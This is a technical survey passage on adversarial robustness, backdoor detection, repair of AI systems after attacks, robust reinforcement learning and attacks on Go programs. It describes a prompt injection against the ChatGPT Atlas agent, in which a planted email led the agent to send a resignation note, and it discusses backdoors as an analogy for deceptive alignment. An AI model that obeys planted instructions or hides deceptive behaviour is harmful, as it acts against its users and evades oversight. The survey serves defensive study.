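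Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to test a version of the algorithm that ignores labels. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters, then either filled the test set with copies of letters it misclassified or mixed in capitals. The algorithm rejected mostly the copies or capitals and was accurate on the rest.

### Small changes, and no abstaining

*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) limits the attacker to moving each test input by at most γ, but requires the learner to label every input. The learner looks for a classifier that labels the training data correctly, even when inputs move by up to γ, and gives each test input the same label as every point from which the attacker could have moved it. The second condition requires no labels. The original input is one of those points, so the classifier gives the altered input and the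 original the same label. Any mistake on an altered input is therefore also a mistake on the original, and ordinary learning theory bounds mistakes on original inputs.

If some classifier in the class has no adversarial risk when the attacker can move inputs by 2γ, the learner's error is at most

(d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same numbers as before, this is about 0.18%. Earlier methods that choose a classifier before seeing the test inputs needed a number of examples exponential in d.

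The distance doubles because the learner receives only the perturbed input, not the original. Two possible originals can each be γ from that input, and so up to 2γ from each other. When no classifier is perfect at 2γ, the error is at most twice the lowest adversarial risk at that distance, plus a term proportional to √(d/n). If the lowest risk at 2γ were 30%, the bound would exceed 60%, which is higher than the 50% error of a coin toss.

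Montasser and colleagues explain why this method does not yield an equally good method for single inputs. In a batch, the attacker must commit to changes that cause many mistakes at once. An attacker that targets only one input can leave the others unchanged and concentrate on that one. A learner that gets one input in 1,000 wrong has an error of only 0.1%, but that low rate does not protect the targeted input if the attacker can choose which one the learner gets wrong.

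Abstaining may help less than it seems to if attackers can make only small changes. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a proof by Tramèr that detecting such attacks is as hard as classifying the inputs correctly, if computation is unlimited. The proof turns a detector into a classifier. Suppose a detector accepts natural inputs and rejects every misclassified input within ε of one. When an attacker has moved an input by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the result for a point the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The original input is one such point, and any other is within ε of the original, so its label is correct too. The search may take far too long to run, so detectors can still be useful in practice.

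### Attackers who expect the model to adapt

The theorems for both methods hold for every batch, so they cover an attacker who predicts how the learner will respond. Rejectron is deterministic, so an attacker can calculate which inputs it will reject. Defences that retrain or adjust a neural network at test time usually have no such proof, and attackers who plan for the adjustment can defeat many of them.

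A defender that retrains on the test batch is harder to attack than one whose network is fixed. The attacker must find a batch that fools the network the defender will produce from that same batch, so changing the batch also changes the network to be fooled. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) introduces an attack that accounts for this retraining. The attack broke earlier transductive defences that had withstood AutoAttack. Those defences had seemed robust because they were tested with attacks that didn't target the retrained network.

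*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reports similar results for a range of image defences that adapt at test time. None was significantly more robust than a fixed model, and some made the underlying model weaker.

One exception was a defence that repeats adversarial training at test time with fresh randomness, which made networks more robust to the attacks in the 2021 study. An attacker can simulate this retraining but can't know which network it will produce, just as an attacker facing a mixture of classifiers knows the probability of each classifier but not which one will be used. A stronger attack could still find batches that fool most of the networks the retraining is likely to produce, so the results don't prove that the defence is robust.

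### Catching a backdoor as it opens

An attacker who supplies the model can change the model instead of the inputs. One such change is a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. A defender who inspects the model before any input arrives may be unable to find the backdoor. In a 2022 construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from the original, even with full access to its weights.

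In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a four-step game to study what changes if the defender can wait for the input before moving.

1. The attacker, who knows how the defender will test for backdoors, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
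4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. An attacker who saw the trigger first could pick the f that outputs 1 on the trigger, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether or not there was a backdoor, the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, and an input on which that function almost certainly outputs 0. The defender could only guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1.

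With a random trigger and unlimited computation, the defender can win with probability

1 − (a constant between fixed limits) × dε,

or 1/2 if that is larger, where d is the VC dimension. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can choose d points that the class can label in every possible way, and change the label of the trigger alone. Nothing about the other labels shows that this one is wrong.

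To detect a backdoor, the defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns from them to predict the label of the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output. With enough repetitions, the probability that the defender is wrong is at most about 15dε, which is 1.5% for d = 100 and ε = 0.00001. If d were a million, ε would have to be below about three in a billion to keep this bound under 5%.

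### When the defender can't compute everything

The best general detector takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study what a defender can do in polynomial time. If a learner can efficiently learn every function in a class from examples, the voting method defends that class efficiently. The converse is false, at least in a standard model where programs can consult a huge table of random values. In that model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is efficient to defend but not to learn.

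For decision trees, a defender can do better than relearning the function. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes the answer on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and a leaf with a different answer in the altered tree. Any input that reaches the same two leaves also gets a changed answer. If the leaves are at depths k₁ and k₂, at least one input in 2^(k₁ + k₂) reaches both, so the depths must add up to more than 40, and at least one leaf must be at a depth of more than 20.

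The probability that a random input reaches a leaf more than 20 questions deep in the original tree is less than 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore run the tree once and report a backdoor whenever the leaf is that deep. This gives false alarms and missed backdoors at most about 0.1% of the time.

Obfuscation can defeat any efficient defender, even one that sees the trigger. Assuming that certain standard cryptographic tools exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing when the attacker can use any polynomial-size circuit. Their attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. It then makes a version that can't compute the output at the trigger, inserts a wrong answer there, and scrambles the code so that nobody can efficiently detect the change. The backdoor changes the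 output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of bits in an input, so a defender with unlimited time would easily detect it.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because the conditions under which such a system misbehaves aren't chosen at random, so a defence that depends on a random trigger may not carry over. Relearning the function is also unsatisfying, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They have more hope for methods like the decision-tree test, which examine how the model computed its answer. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer would also have the advantage of access to the whole training history.

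### A watermark, a defence or an attack on everyone

Computation also decides who wins in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that nearly every learnable two-class task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Two players, Alice and Bob, exchange classifiers and queries (inputs to label). A circuit of size S, which roughly measures the amount of computation, is enough to learn the task with error ε.

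| | Alice sends | Bob sends | Alice's computation | Bob's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A classifier and queries | Labels | S | Less than about √S/log S |
| Defence | Queries, after seeing Bob's classifier | A classifier, then an alarm or no alarm | Less than about √S/log S | About S |
| Transferable attack | Queries only | Labels | S | S |

A watermark lets Alice recognise a copy of her classifier. She plants a backdoor in it and sends queries that Bob can't tell from ordinary ones. If he relies on her classifier, he gets more than a fraction 2ε of them wrong, and he lacks the computing power to correct its answers. Someone who had trained a separate classifier with Alice's resources could answer the queries correctly.

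A defence requires Bob's classifier to have an error of at most ε on natural inputs, and Bob must not raise the alarm over natural queries. For any queries Alice sends after studying the classifier, either the classifier must get at most a 7ε fraction of them wrong or Bob must raise the alarm. Bob commits to the classifier before Alice chooses her queries, but he decides whether to raise the alarm after she sends them.

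In a transferable attack, the attacker moves first, sending natural-looking queries without ever seeing the defender's classifier. Even after seeing the queries, any defender with the same resources as the attacker gets more than a 2ε fraction of them wrong.

The proof turns this into a zero-sum game between circuits that plant watermarks and circuits that try to remove them. Each player's pure strategies are all the circuits up to a certain size. This set is exponentially large but finite, so by von Neumann's theorem the game has a value and a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If the value is good enough for Bob, his equilibrium strategy provides a defence. He trains a classifier, sends it to Alice and runs the equilibrium strategy on her queries. He raises the alarm if that strategy detects an attack, or if its labels often differ from the classifier's. If the value favours Alice, her strategy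 provides either a watermark or a transferable attack.

The square root probably comes from the computation needed to run a mixture. Głuch and colleagues use results by Lipton and Young, who showed that a player can come close to the value of the game by mixing a number of strategies proportional to the logarithm of the opponent's number of options. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, so a near-optimal mixture needs on the order of s log s circuits. If each has size s, the total is about s² log s. Głuch and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender needs about T² computation against an attacker with computation T, or a trillion steps against an attacker's million.

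The theorem doesn't determine which of the three a particular task allows, and whichever exists may work only for some fraction of input lengths. Two other results narrow this down. Classes with a limited VC dimension always allow a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computation, so they rule out transferable attacks. Any task with a transferable attack provides pairs of distributions that differ greatly but that no small enough circuit can tell apart, a basic ingredient of cryptography.

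Głuch and colleagues also construct a transferable attack. The task is to decide which side of a hidden line a point on a circle lies on, and half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption. The attacker learns the line to within about ε, picks a point close to it and encrypts the point, so the defender can't tell that it is a hard one. In their sketch of the proof, a defender with computation of about 1/ε² gets about 10ε² of ordinary inputs wrong and about 5ε of the attacker's queries wrong. At ε = 0.01, those error rates are 0.1% and 5%, even though the attacker uses far less computation than the defender. This task falls slightly outside the theorem because encrypted answers can take several correct forms.

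### How long does it take to repair everything?

A developer can also move last over weeks or months by repairing a system each time someone finds a working attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when this process eventually blocks every attack. Suppose there are N possible attacks and three conditions hold.

- In every round, each attack that still works has at least a chance ε of discovery, whatever happened before.
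- The developer repairs every attack it discovers before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

A particular attack survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one attack survives is no more than the sum of the individual chances. If T is the round by which the developer has blocked everything, then

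P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The expected value of T is the sum of P(T > t) over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding up the bound gives

E[T] ≤ N × [1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …] = N/ε.

With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000 rounds, but the true figure is far lower. In the early rounds, N(1 − ε)ᵗ is greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping those terms at 1 gives an expected time of at most about 787 rounds.

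To be 95% sure of having blocked everything, the developer needs N(1 − ε)ᵗ to be at most 0.05. Since (1 − ε)ᵗ is at most e^(−εt), it is enough that

t ≥ ln(N/0.05)/ε = ln(20,000)/0.01 ≈ 990.3,

which rounds up to 991. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 69 rounds, while halving the chance of discovery doubles the total.

An ε of 0.01 is demanding, however, because with 1,000 open attacks it requires finding at least ten per round on average. A tester who tries one attack at random each round has a 0.001 chance of finding any particular one, and takes about 7,485 rounds on average to find them all. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten, and repairing one attack blocks its whole family, the average falls to about 519 rounds.

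### New attacks, failed repairs and lost repairs

The list of possible attacks may grow, since longer conversations and new tools allow attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each attack keeps at least some fixed chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the developer will eventually block it. But the developer may never have blocked every attack at once. For example, if the list is endless and the developer blocks attack t in round t, each attack is eventually blocked, but attack t + 1 is still open after round t.

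A steady flow of new attacks has the same effect. If ten appear each round and the defender has a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack, the number open settles at around 1,000. The defender closes each one after 100 rounds on average, but an attacker needs only one that is still open.

Imperfect repairs slow the process but don't stop it. If a repair works only half the time, the effective ε falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and reaching 95% confidence takes 1,981 rounds instead of 991. This assumes that every discovered attack has at least a 50% chance of repair, whatever has happened before. If some kinds of attack can't be repaired at all, the developer will never finish.

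Repairs that don't last are a bigger problem. Suppose each blocked attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening in each round, perhaps because new training disrupted an earlier fix. In the long run, about 91 of the 1,000 attacks are open (a share of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01)), and more rounds won't reduce that number. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can weaken a language model's safety training, so the third condition needs checking after every update. They suggest keeping a growing list of past attacks that each new version must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through. They built a small version of this check in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Passing the check shows only that a model handles the listed prompts correctly.

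The discovery condition can fail as well. If testers lose interest in a type of attack, its chance of discovery may fall over time. If the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the developer will still find the attack eventually, but if it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of such attacks will never be found. An automated attacker that settles on a few tactics may have no chance of finding others. A model whose answers vary randomly may also count as repaired even if an attack still works on rare occasions, which is weak protection against someone who can retry.

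### How much protection should a defender buy?

Majumdar and Chavan also model the cost. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds weaknesses, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both and chooses its own search rate, s. It finds the weakness before the defender does with probability s/(s + m), and the break-in then lasts 1/μ on average. This Stackelberg game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's benefit and the defender's loss can differ.

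Let θ be the attacker's benefit per unit of break-in time divided by what it pays per unit of search rate. A small amount of searching brings the attacker a return of θ/(mμ) for each unit it spends. The attacker therefore gives up when mμ is at least θ. Otherwise, the probability of a break-in is

1 − √(mμ/θ).

For example, suppose θ = 4, both rates start at 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of break-in time. At these starting rates, the probability of a break-in is 1/2 and the expected loss is 4. If raising m by one unit costs 1.5 and raising μ by one unit costs 2, the defender minimizes its spending plus expected loss by setting m to about 1.09 and μ to about 1.63. It then spends about 1.40 and expects to lose 1.63, for a total of 3.03. Deterring the attacker completely would cost 3.43, so the defender accepts a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

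If repairing break-ins becomes cheaper while the defender is still paying for both repair and finding weaknesses, the defender shifts money from finding weaknesses to repair. The chance of a break-in stays the same, but break-ins become shorter. This helps when damage accumulates over time, as with a hijacked account, but much less when the harm is immediate, as when an agent sends out a password. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks.

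### Finding and patching attacks on ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI described a similar process in December 2025 for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The agent can read pages and emails and act on the user's behalf, which exposes it to prompt injections. OpenAI reported that its automated red-teaming had found a new class of these attacks. In response, it released a newly trained version of the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

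TechInformed describes one example in which the automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed its instructions. After the update, the defences flagged the attempt. The repair therefore worked on the attack that prompted it, but Majumdar and Chavan's model requires more than that. OpenAI did not claim a guarantee and said that the nature of prompt injection makes one "challenging".

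OpenAI also expects the list of attacks to keep growing. Fortune (2025) quotes the company saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent's ability to act for users "expands the security threat surface". OpenAI therefore aims to respond quickly, which in the investment game means raising both m and μ. GPT-Red continued this approach in 2026.

According to ITPro, OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. The agent therefore gets more practice on its current weaknesses but less on attacks it already resists. Unless the developer reruns old attacks on each new version, it may not notice if one starts working again.

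## In robust reinforcement learning, when does nature choose?

The attackers so far have been people or programs that try to cause harm. Robust reinforcement learning applies the same mathematics to a world that has no intentions. An engineer who trains a delivery drone in a simulator doesn't know exactly how the real drone will respond to its controls, so she looks for a policy that works even if the drone responds in the worst way she considers possible. In the game, an imaginary opponent called nature picks that response.

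The basic model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and incurs a loss ℓ(s, a, s′). The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Later losses count for less, so the total is

ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …,

where ℓₜ is the loss at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the engineer knows only that the transition rule P belongs to an *uncertainty set*, for example all the rules that fit her flight data. The agent commits to a policy and nature replies with the worst rule in the set, so the agent's guarantee is a min-max value. (Most papers count rewards instead of losses and therefore write the same quantity as a maximum of a minimum.)

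### What nature knows within one step

Suppose nature picks a number u between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives the agent a reward of u, and action 2 gives a reward of 1 − u. The loss is 1 minus the reward.

If nature sees the action before choosing, it answers action 1 with u = 0 and action 2 with u = 1, and the agent gets nothing. If nature sees only the probability x with which the agent takes action 1, the expected reward is

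xu + (1 − x)(1 − u).

This is linear in u, so nature does best by choosing an endpoint, which leaves the agent with the smaller of x and 1 − x. The agent maximizes this by tossing a fair coin, and gets 1/2. If nature commits first and the agent sees u, the agent takes the better action and gets at least 1/2.

| What nature sees | Agent's best policy | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Any | 0 | 1 |
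| The probabilities | Even coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nothing, and the agent sees u | The better action | At least 1/2 | At most 1/2 |

The first two rows differ in the same way as an attacker who sees the draw and one who sees only the odds. An agent that can't randomise gets 0 in the second row too, because its policy reveals its action.

### Once, or at every step?

When there is more than one step, it also matters whether nature can change its choice. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which corresponds to a *static* nature that chooses once. Wind changes during the flight, which corresponds to a *dynamic* nature that chooses again at every step.

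*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that amounts to repeating the one-step game. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability u, and action 2 does so with probability 1 − u. Otherwise the agent lands in a bad state, where it loses 1. From either state, it returns to the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that landed in the bad state every time would lose 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74.

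Suppose nature must choose u once, as either 0 or 1. The agent tosses a coin to pick its action on its first visit. Where the agent lands reveals u, and from then on it always takes the right action, so its expected loss is 0.9/2 = 0.45. The table compares this with other rules for nature.

| How nature chooses u | What the agent may do | Agent's lowest guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once, 0 or 1, and announces it | Anything | 0 |
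| Once, 0 or 1 | Learn from experience | 0.45 |
| Once, 0 or 1 | Use the same probabilities every time | 2.37 |
| Once, anywhere from 0 to 1 | Anything | 2.37 |
| Every time, before the action | Anything | 2.37 |
| Every time, after the action | Anything | 4.74 |

A static nature does much better when it can pick numbers between 0 and 1. It sets u = 1/2, so both actions lead to the good state half the time and the agent learns nothing useful from experience. Secretly flipping a coin to choose either 0 or 1 would not work as well, because the agent would discover the result on its first visit. In earlier games, randomising between two options could replace a missing average, but here averaging two transition rules is a stronger choice than randomising between them.

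### Choosing separately in each state

A dynamic nature can do no more harm than a static one if the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, or if it is state rectangular and convex. A set is *state-action rectangular* if nature can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action without limiting its choices for the others. It is *state rectangular* if nature can choose separately in each state, but one choice may fix the probabilities for every action in that state. The repeated game is only state rectangular, because one number u governs both actions. If each action had its own number, nature would set both to zero and the agent would always lose, whether or not nature saw the action first.

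Satia and Lave studied the state-action version in 1973. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed it in 2005, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to state rectangular sets in 2013. The main tool is the *robust Bellman equation*. Let V(s) be the lowest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee from state s. For a state-action rectangular set,

V(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ℓ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

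where the sum runs over the next states s′. Solving a problem this way, one state at a time, is called dynamic programming.

For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it costs nothing, but it then breaks with a probability that the engineer can only place between 0.1 and 0.3. Servicing it costs 1 and lowers that range to between 0 and 0.05. A broken machine costs 10 and works again at the next step. Nature always picks the highest probability, so with γ = 0.9 the equations are

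V(broken) = 10 + 0.9 V(working),

V(working) = the smaller of 0.9 [0.3 V(broken) + 0.7 V(working)] and 1 + 0.9 [0.05 V(broken) + 0.95 V(working)].

The solution is to service the machine at every step, which gives a loss of about 13.9. Always running it could give a loss of 21.3. An engineer who trusted the lowest probabilities would have preferred to run it, because the losses would have appeared to be 8.3 for running and 10 for servicing.

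A computer can solve these equations by starting with a guess for V, calculating the right-hand sides, and using the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Starting from zero, 74 rounds are enough to bring both values within 0.01 of the solution.

For a rectangular set, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or repeatedly, and the equations don't specify which. Grand-Clément explains that when the agent uses the same rule on every visit to a state, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are transition probabilities. Such a process always has a best policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing from being able to change its choice.

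### When a deterministic policy is enough

With a state-action rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise. With a state rectangular set it may have to, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min over x of max over P of Σ x(a) P(s, a, s′) [ℓ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where x(a) is the probability of action a and the sum now runs over actions as well as next states. Grand-Clément proves that the agent rarely has to mix many actions. If k independent numbers describe nature's options in a state, the agent needs at most k + 1 actions there. In the repeated game k is 1, so two actions would be enough even if the agent had a hundred.

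The best probabilities can be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, action 1 ends the game with probability p and gives a reward of 1 if it does, while action 2 ends it with probability 1 − p and gives a reward of 2 if it does. If the game continues, the agent tries again, with the rewards halved each time. A deterministic agent is not guaranteed any reward. The best agent takes action 1 with probability √3 − 1, about 0.732, and is guaranteed an expected reward of about 0.845. Because √3 − 1 is irrational, an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate this policy.

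If the set is state rectangular, convex and compact, the duality gap is zero. Grand-Clément's proof applies Sion's minimax theorem within each state, because the total loss isn't convex in the policy or concave in the transition rule, even in Sion's weaker sense, so minimax theorems don't apply to it directly. With V held fixed, the expression in the Bellman equation is linear in the agent's probabilities and linear in nature's, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped in each state. Rectangularity then allows the swaps to be made in all states at once.

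For state-action rectangular sets, the gap is zero even without convexity. Nature's worst reply to an action is the same however often the agent takes that action, so nature doesn't need to know the policy. This is another case of the response-function identity, with nature choosing its reply to each action separately.

### Rectangularity as a matter of timing

Rectangularity is an assumption about when nature moves as well as what it may do. Grand-Clément considers a dynamic nature that picks a rule at every step from a compact uncertainty set, which need not be rectangular.

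| When nature chooses at each step | Static game with the same value | Policy the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the state and the action | Smallest state-action rectangular set containing the original | Fixed and deterministic |
| After seeing the state, before the action | Smallest state rectangular set containing the original | Fixed, possibly random |
| Before seeing the state | None in general | May change over time |

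A nature that already knows the state has to choose probabilities only for that state. Any link between its choices in different states therefore has no effect, and the game is the same as if the link didn't exist. When nature also knows the action, links between actions disappear as well. (In the second row, a static nature needs a convex set to do equally well against an agent that learns, as the losses of 0.45 and 2.37 show.)

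In the third row, nature has to guess which state the agent is in. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two possible starting states, and nature can work out every later state but not the first. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 5/16 if it takes action 1 with probability 5/8 on the first step and 1/2 afterwards. If it uses the same probability at every step, it can guarantee at most 3/10.

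### What fails without rectangularity

Suppose a single unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In state 1 the agent loses p whatever it does. In state 2 it can play safe and lose 1, or gamble and lose 2(1 − p). This simplifies another of Grand-Clément's examples.

An agent that knows it will start in state 2 should play safe, because nature would answer a gamble with p = 0. Now suppose that it is equally likely to start in either state, and that nature chooses p before the start. If it always plays safe in state 2, nature sets p = 1 and the expected loss is 1. If it gambles half the time, the expected loss is

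½p + ½ [½ + (1 − p)] = 3/4

for every p. Whatever nature does to hurt the agent in one state helps it in the other, and the agent can exploit that.

The Bellman equation misses this hedge because it calculates the best action in state 2 from what can happen there and afterwards, without considering that the agent might have started somewhere else. An engineer who used it anyway would in effect let nature pick p = 1 in state 1 and p = 0 in state 2. She would tell the agent to play safe and accept a worst-case loss of 1 when 3/4 was possible.

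Without rectangularity, a dynamic nature can also be much worse for the agent than a static one. Suppose there are two rooms and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same room. Nature chooses the probability λ that the agent is in the first room next, and λ must be the same whichever room the agent is in now. A dynamic nature can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1 so that the agent changes rooms every time and earns nothing. A static nature's best choice is λ ≈ 0.47, which gives the agent an expected discounted return of about 4.99 when γ = 0.9.

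Even finding the worst rule for a known policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which nature tries to keep the agent away from the one rewarding state for as long as possible. This requires finding a route that visits every state once and returns to the start, a standard problem with no known efficient solution.

A cleverer equation of the same kind cannot avoid these problems altogether either. Grand-Clément's notes include a 2026 theorem for convex and compact sets with at least two states and two actions. If, for every reward function and discount factor, a single policy is optimal however the starting state is chosen, including at random, then the set must be state rectangular.

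The theorem doesn't rule out methods for narrower classes of problems. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes every transition as a fixed mixture of a few shared factors and lets nature choose each factor separately. States that share a factor change together, but the duality gap is still zero and the agent can be deterministic. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives nature one overall budget for changing the transition probabilities. It notes that the hardness proof needs a set containing transition rules that differ as much as possible. With a small budget, nature's task is more like packing a small bag with the most valuable items, which is much easier.

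### An agent that can learn

In the repeated game, an agent with memory could beat the value that the Bellman equation gives. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this can happen. They give each player one of three levels of information: the whole history, the current state and the time, or the current state alone. That makes nine pairings, which they study in four settings. The table shows how many pairings have a Bellman equation that gives the right value.

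| Uncertainty set | Agent | Equation valid |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | Random or deterministic | 9 of 9 |
| State rectangular, convex | Random | 9 of 9 |
| State rectangular, not convex | Random | 7 of 9 |
| State rectangular | Deterministic | 6 of 9 |

In all five failures, the agent has more information than nature. The equation always holds if nature has at least as much information as the agent. It also holds for all nine pairings if swapping its minimum and maximum leaves its solution unchanged, so duality in a single step determines whether memory matters over the whole game.

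An agent can gain from its extra information without observing anything. Suppose the agent in the repeated game must be deterministic and nature chooses u once. The Bellman equation for deterministic agents gives a loss of 4.74. But an agent with a clock can alternate between the two actions. If nature picks the u that makes the first action fail, the second succeeds, and the agent loses only 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ + …, or about 2.62. Similarly, a deterministic agent can use past chance events to randomize its actions if nature can't see those events.

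Wang and colleagues argue that the engineer should choose nature's information to suit the application. If the real environment is a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities, nature should use the same rule throughout. If hidden variables affect the outcome, the environment will seem to respond to the past, so a nature with a memory is a better model. For an agent with a memory facing a nature without one, they propose a policy that explores and learns, and its result approaches the best possible as γ approaches 1.

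*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) states separate theorems for when nature sees the agent's current action and when it doesn't, and proves the second. If nature sees the action, the value is the same for all nine pairings. If it doesn't, a fixed rule is still best for the agent when nature can use the whole history.

*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) considers the long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. When the matching Bellman equation has a solution, an agent with a fixed rule does as well as one with a memory, provided that nature may use its memory too. The paper gives a further condition under which the duality gap is zero. Its main theorem does not cover the case where the agent has a memory but nature must keep to one choice. Memory can help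 the agent in that case, as the repeated game shows. If u is 0 or 1, an agent that learns loses at most once, so its average loss is zero, while an agent that tosses a coin on every visit loses 1/4 per step forever.

### When the agent can't see the state

A real drone has only an estimate of its position. Bovy and colleagues study robust problems in which the agent, nature or both see only part of the state. Nature sees each action before choosing probabilities in the "agent first" order, but not in the "nature first" order. In one example, which has the same structure as the one-step game, the agent's best expected reward is 30 when it goes first and 150 when nature does. If nature sees the action, it sets p to 0.1 or 0.9, whichever is worse for that action. Otherwise it chooses p = 0.5 and the agent tosses a coin. The agent sees the whole state in this example, but they show that the order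 also matters in some rectangular problems with hidden information.

"Nature first" refers only to the order of turns within a step. In both versions, the agent commits to its whole policy before nature does. Bovy and colleagues prove that, over a fixed number of steps, the order in which the players commit to their policies makes no difference, because each version has a Nash equilibrium even without rectangularity. The reward can still be 30 under one order of turns and 150 under the other, because these are two different games, each with a zero duality gap. Whether an equilibrium always exists when the game goes on forever is an open question.

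When the agent can't see the state, the value it can guarantee against a static nature can also differ from the value against a dynamic one, even under rectangularity, which would normally make them equal. In a state-action rectangular example, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ against a static nature but only 65½ against a dynamic one. The agent has to rely on its memory, and a dynamic nature can change its choices in response to what has happened so far.

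Some cases fall between the two extremes. Bovy and colleagues imagine a city that tries out different positions for the monitors around a no-fly zone and then fixes them in place, so the drone's chance of being caught can change at first but not later. They call this property "stickiness", and it can depend on what nature has observed.

### Adversaries that learn

A robot controlled by a neural network has too many states to solve the Bellman equation for each one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore trains a second network to play nature. This network learns to disturb a simulated robot, while the controller learns to keep the robot working. The two networks take turns training, with one held fixed while the other learns. At each step, both see the state and act at the same time, so this nature is dynamic but doesn't see the controller's action before choosing its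 own.

Training in turns can cycle here, as it can in adversarial training. In the one-step game, a Stackelberg version would account for nature's reply when updating the controller, which would then settle on a fair coin flip. In either version, the controller trains only against disturbances that the second network finds. A different network, trained after the controller is finished, might find worse ones.

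### Beating the Go programs

Researchers have run that kind of test on KataGo, one of the strongest programs that play the board game Go, which learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, so KataGo committed first and the attacker replied. The most successful attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which it then fails to protect from capture.

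Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The attack could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move. KataGo searches after its opponent moves, but the search relies on a network that the attacker has already studied. If the network misjudges most positions with such a ring, a longer search may repeat the mistake. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

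KataGo's developers then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training the attackers further. A new ring attack won 65% of games against a version from December 2023 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the developers added positions from that attack and from a different kind of attack. The researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

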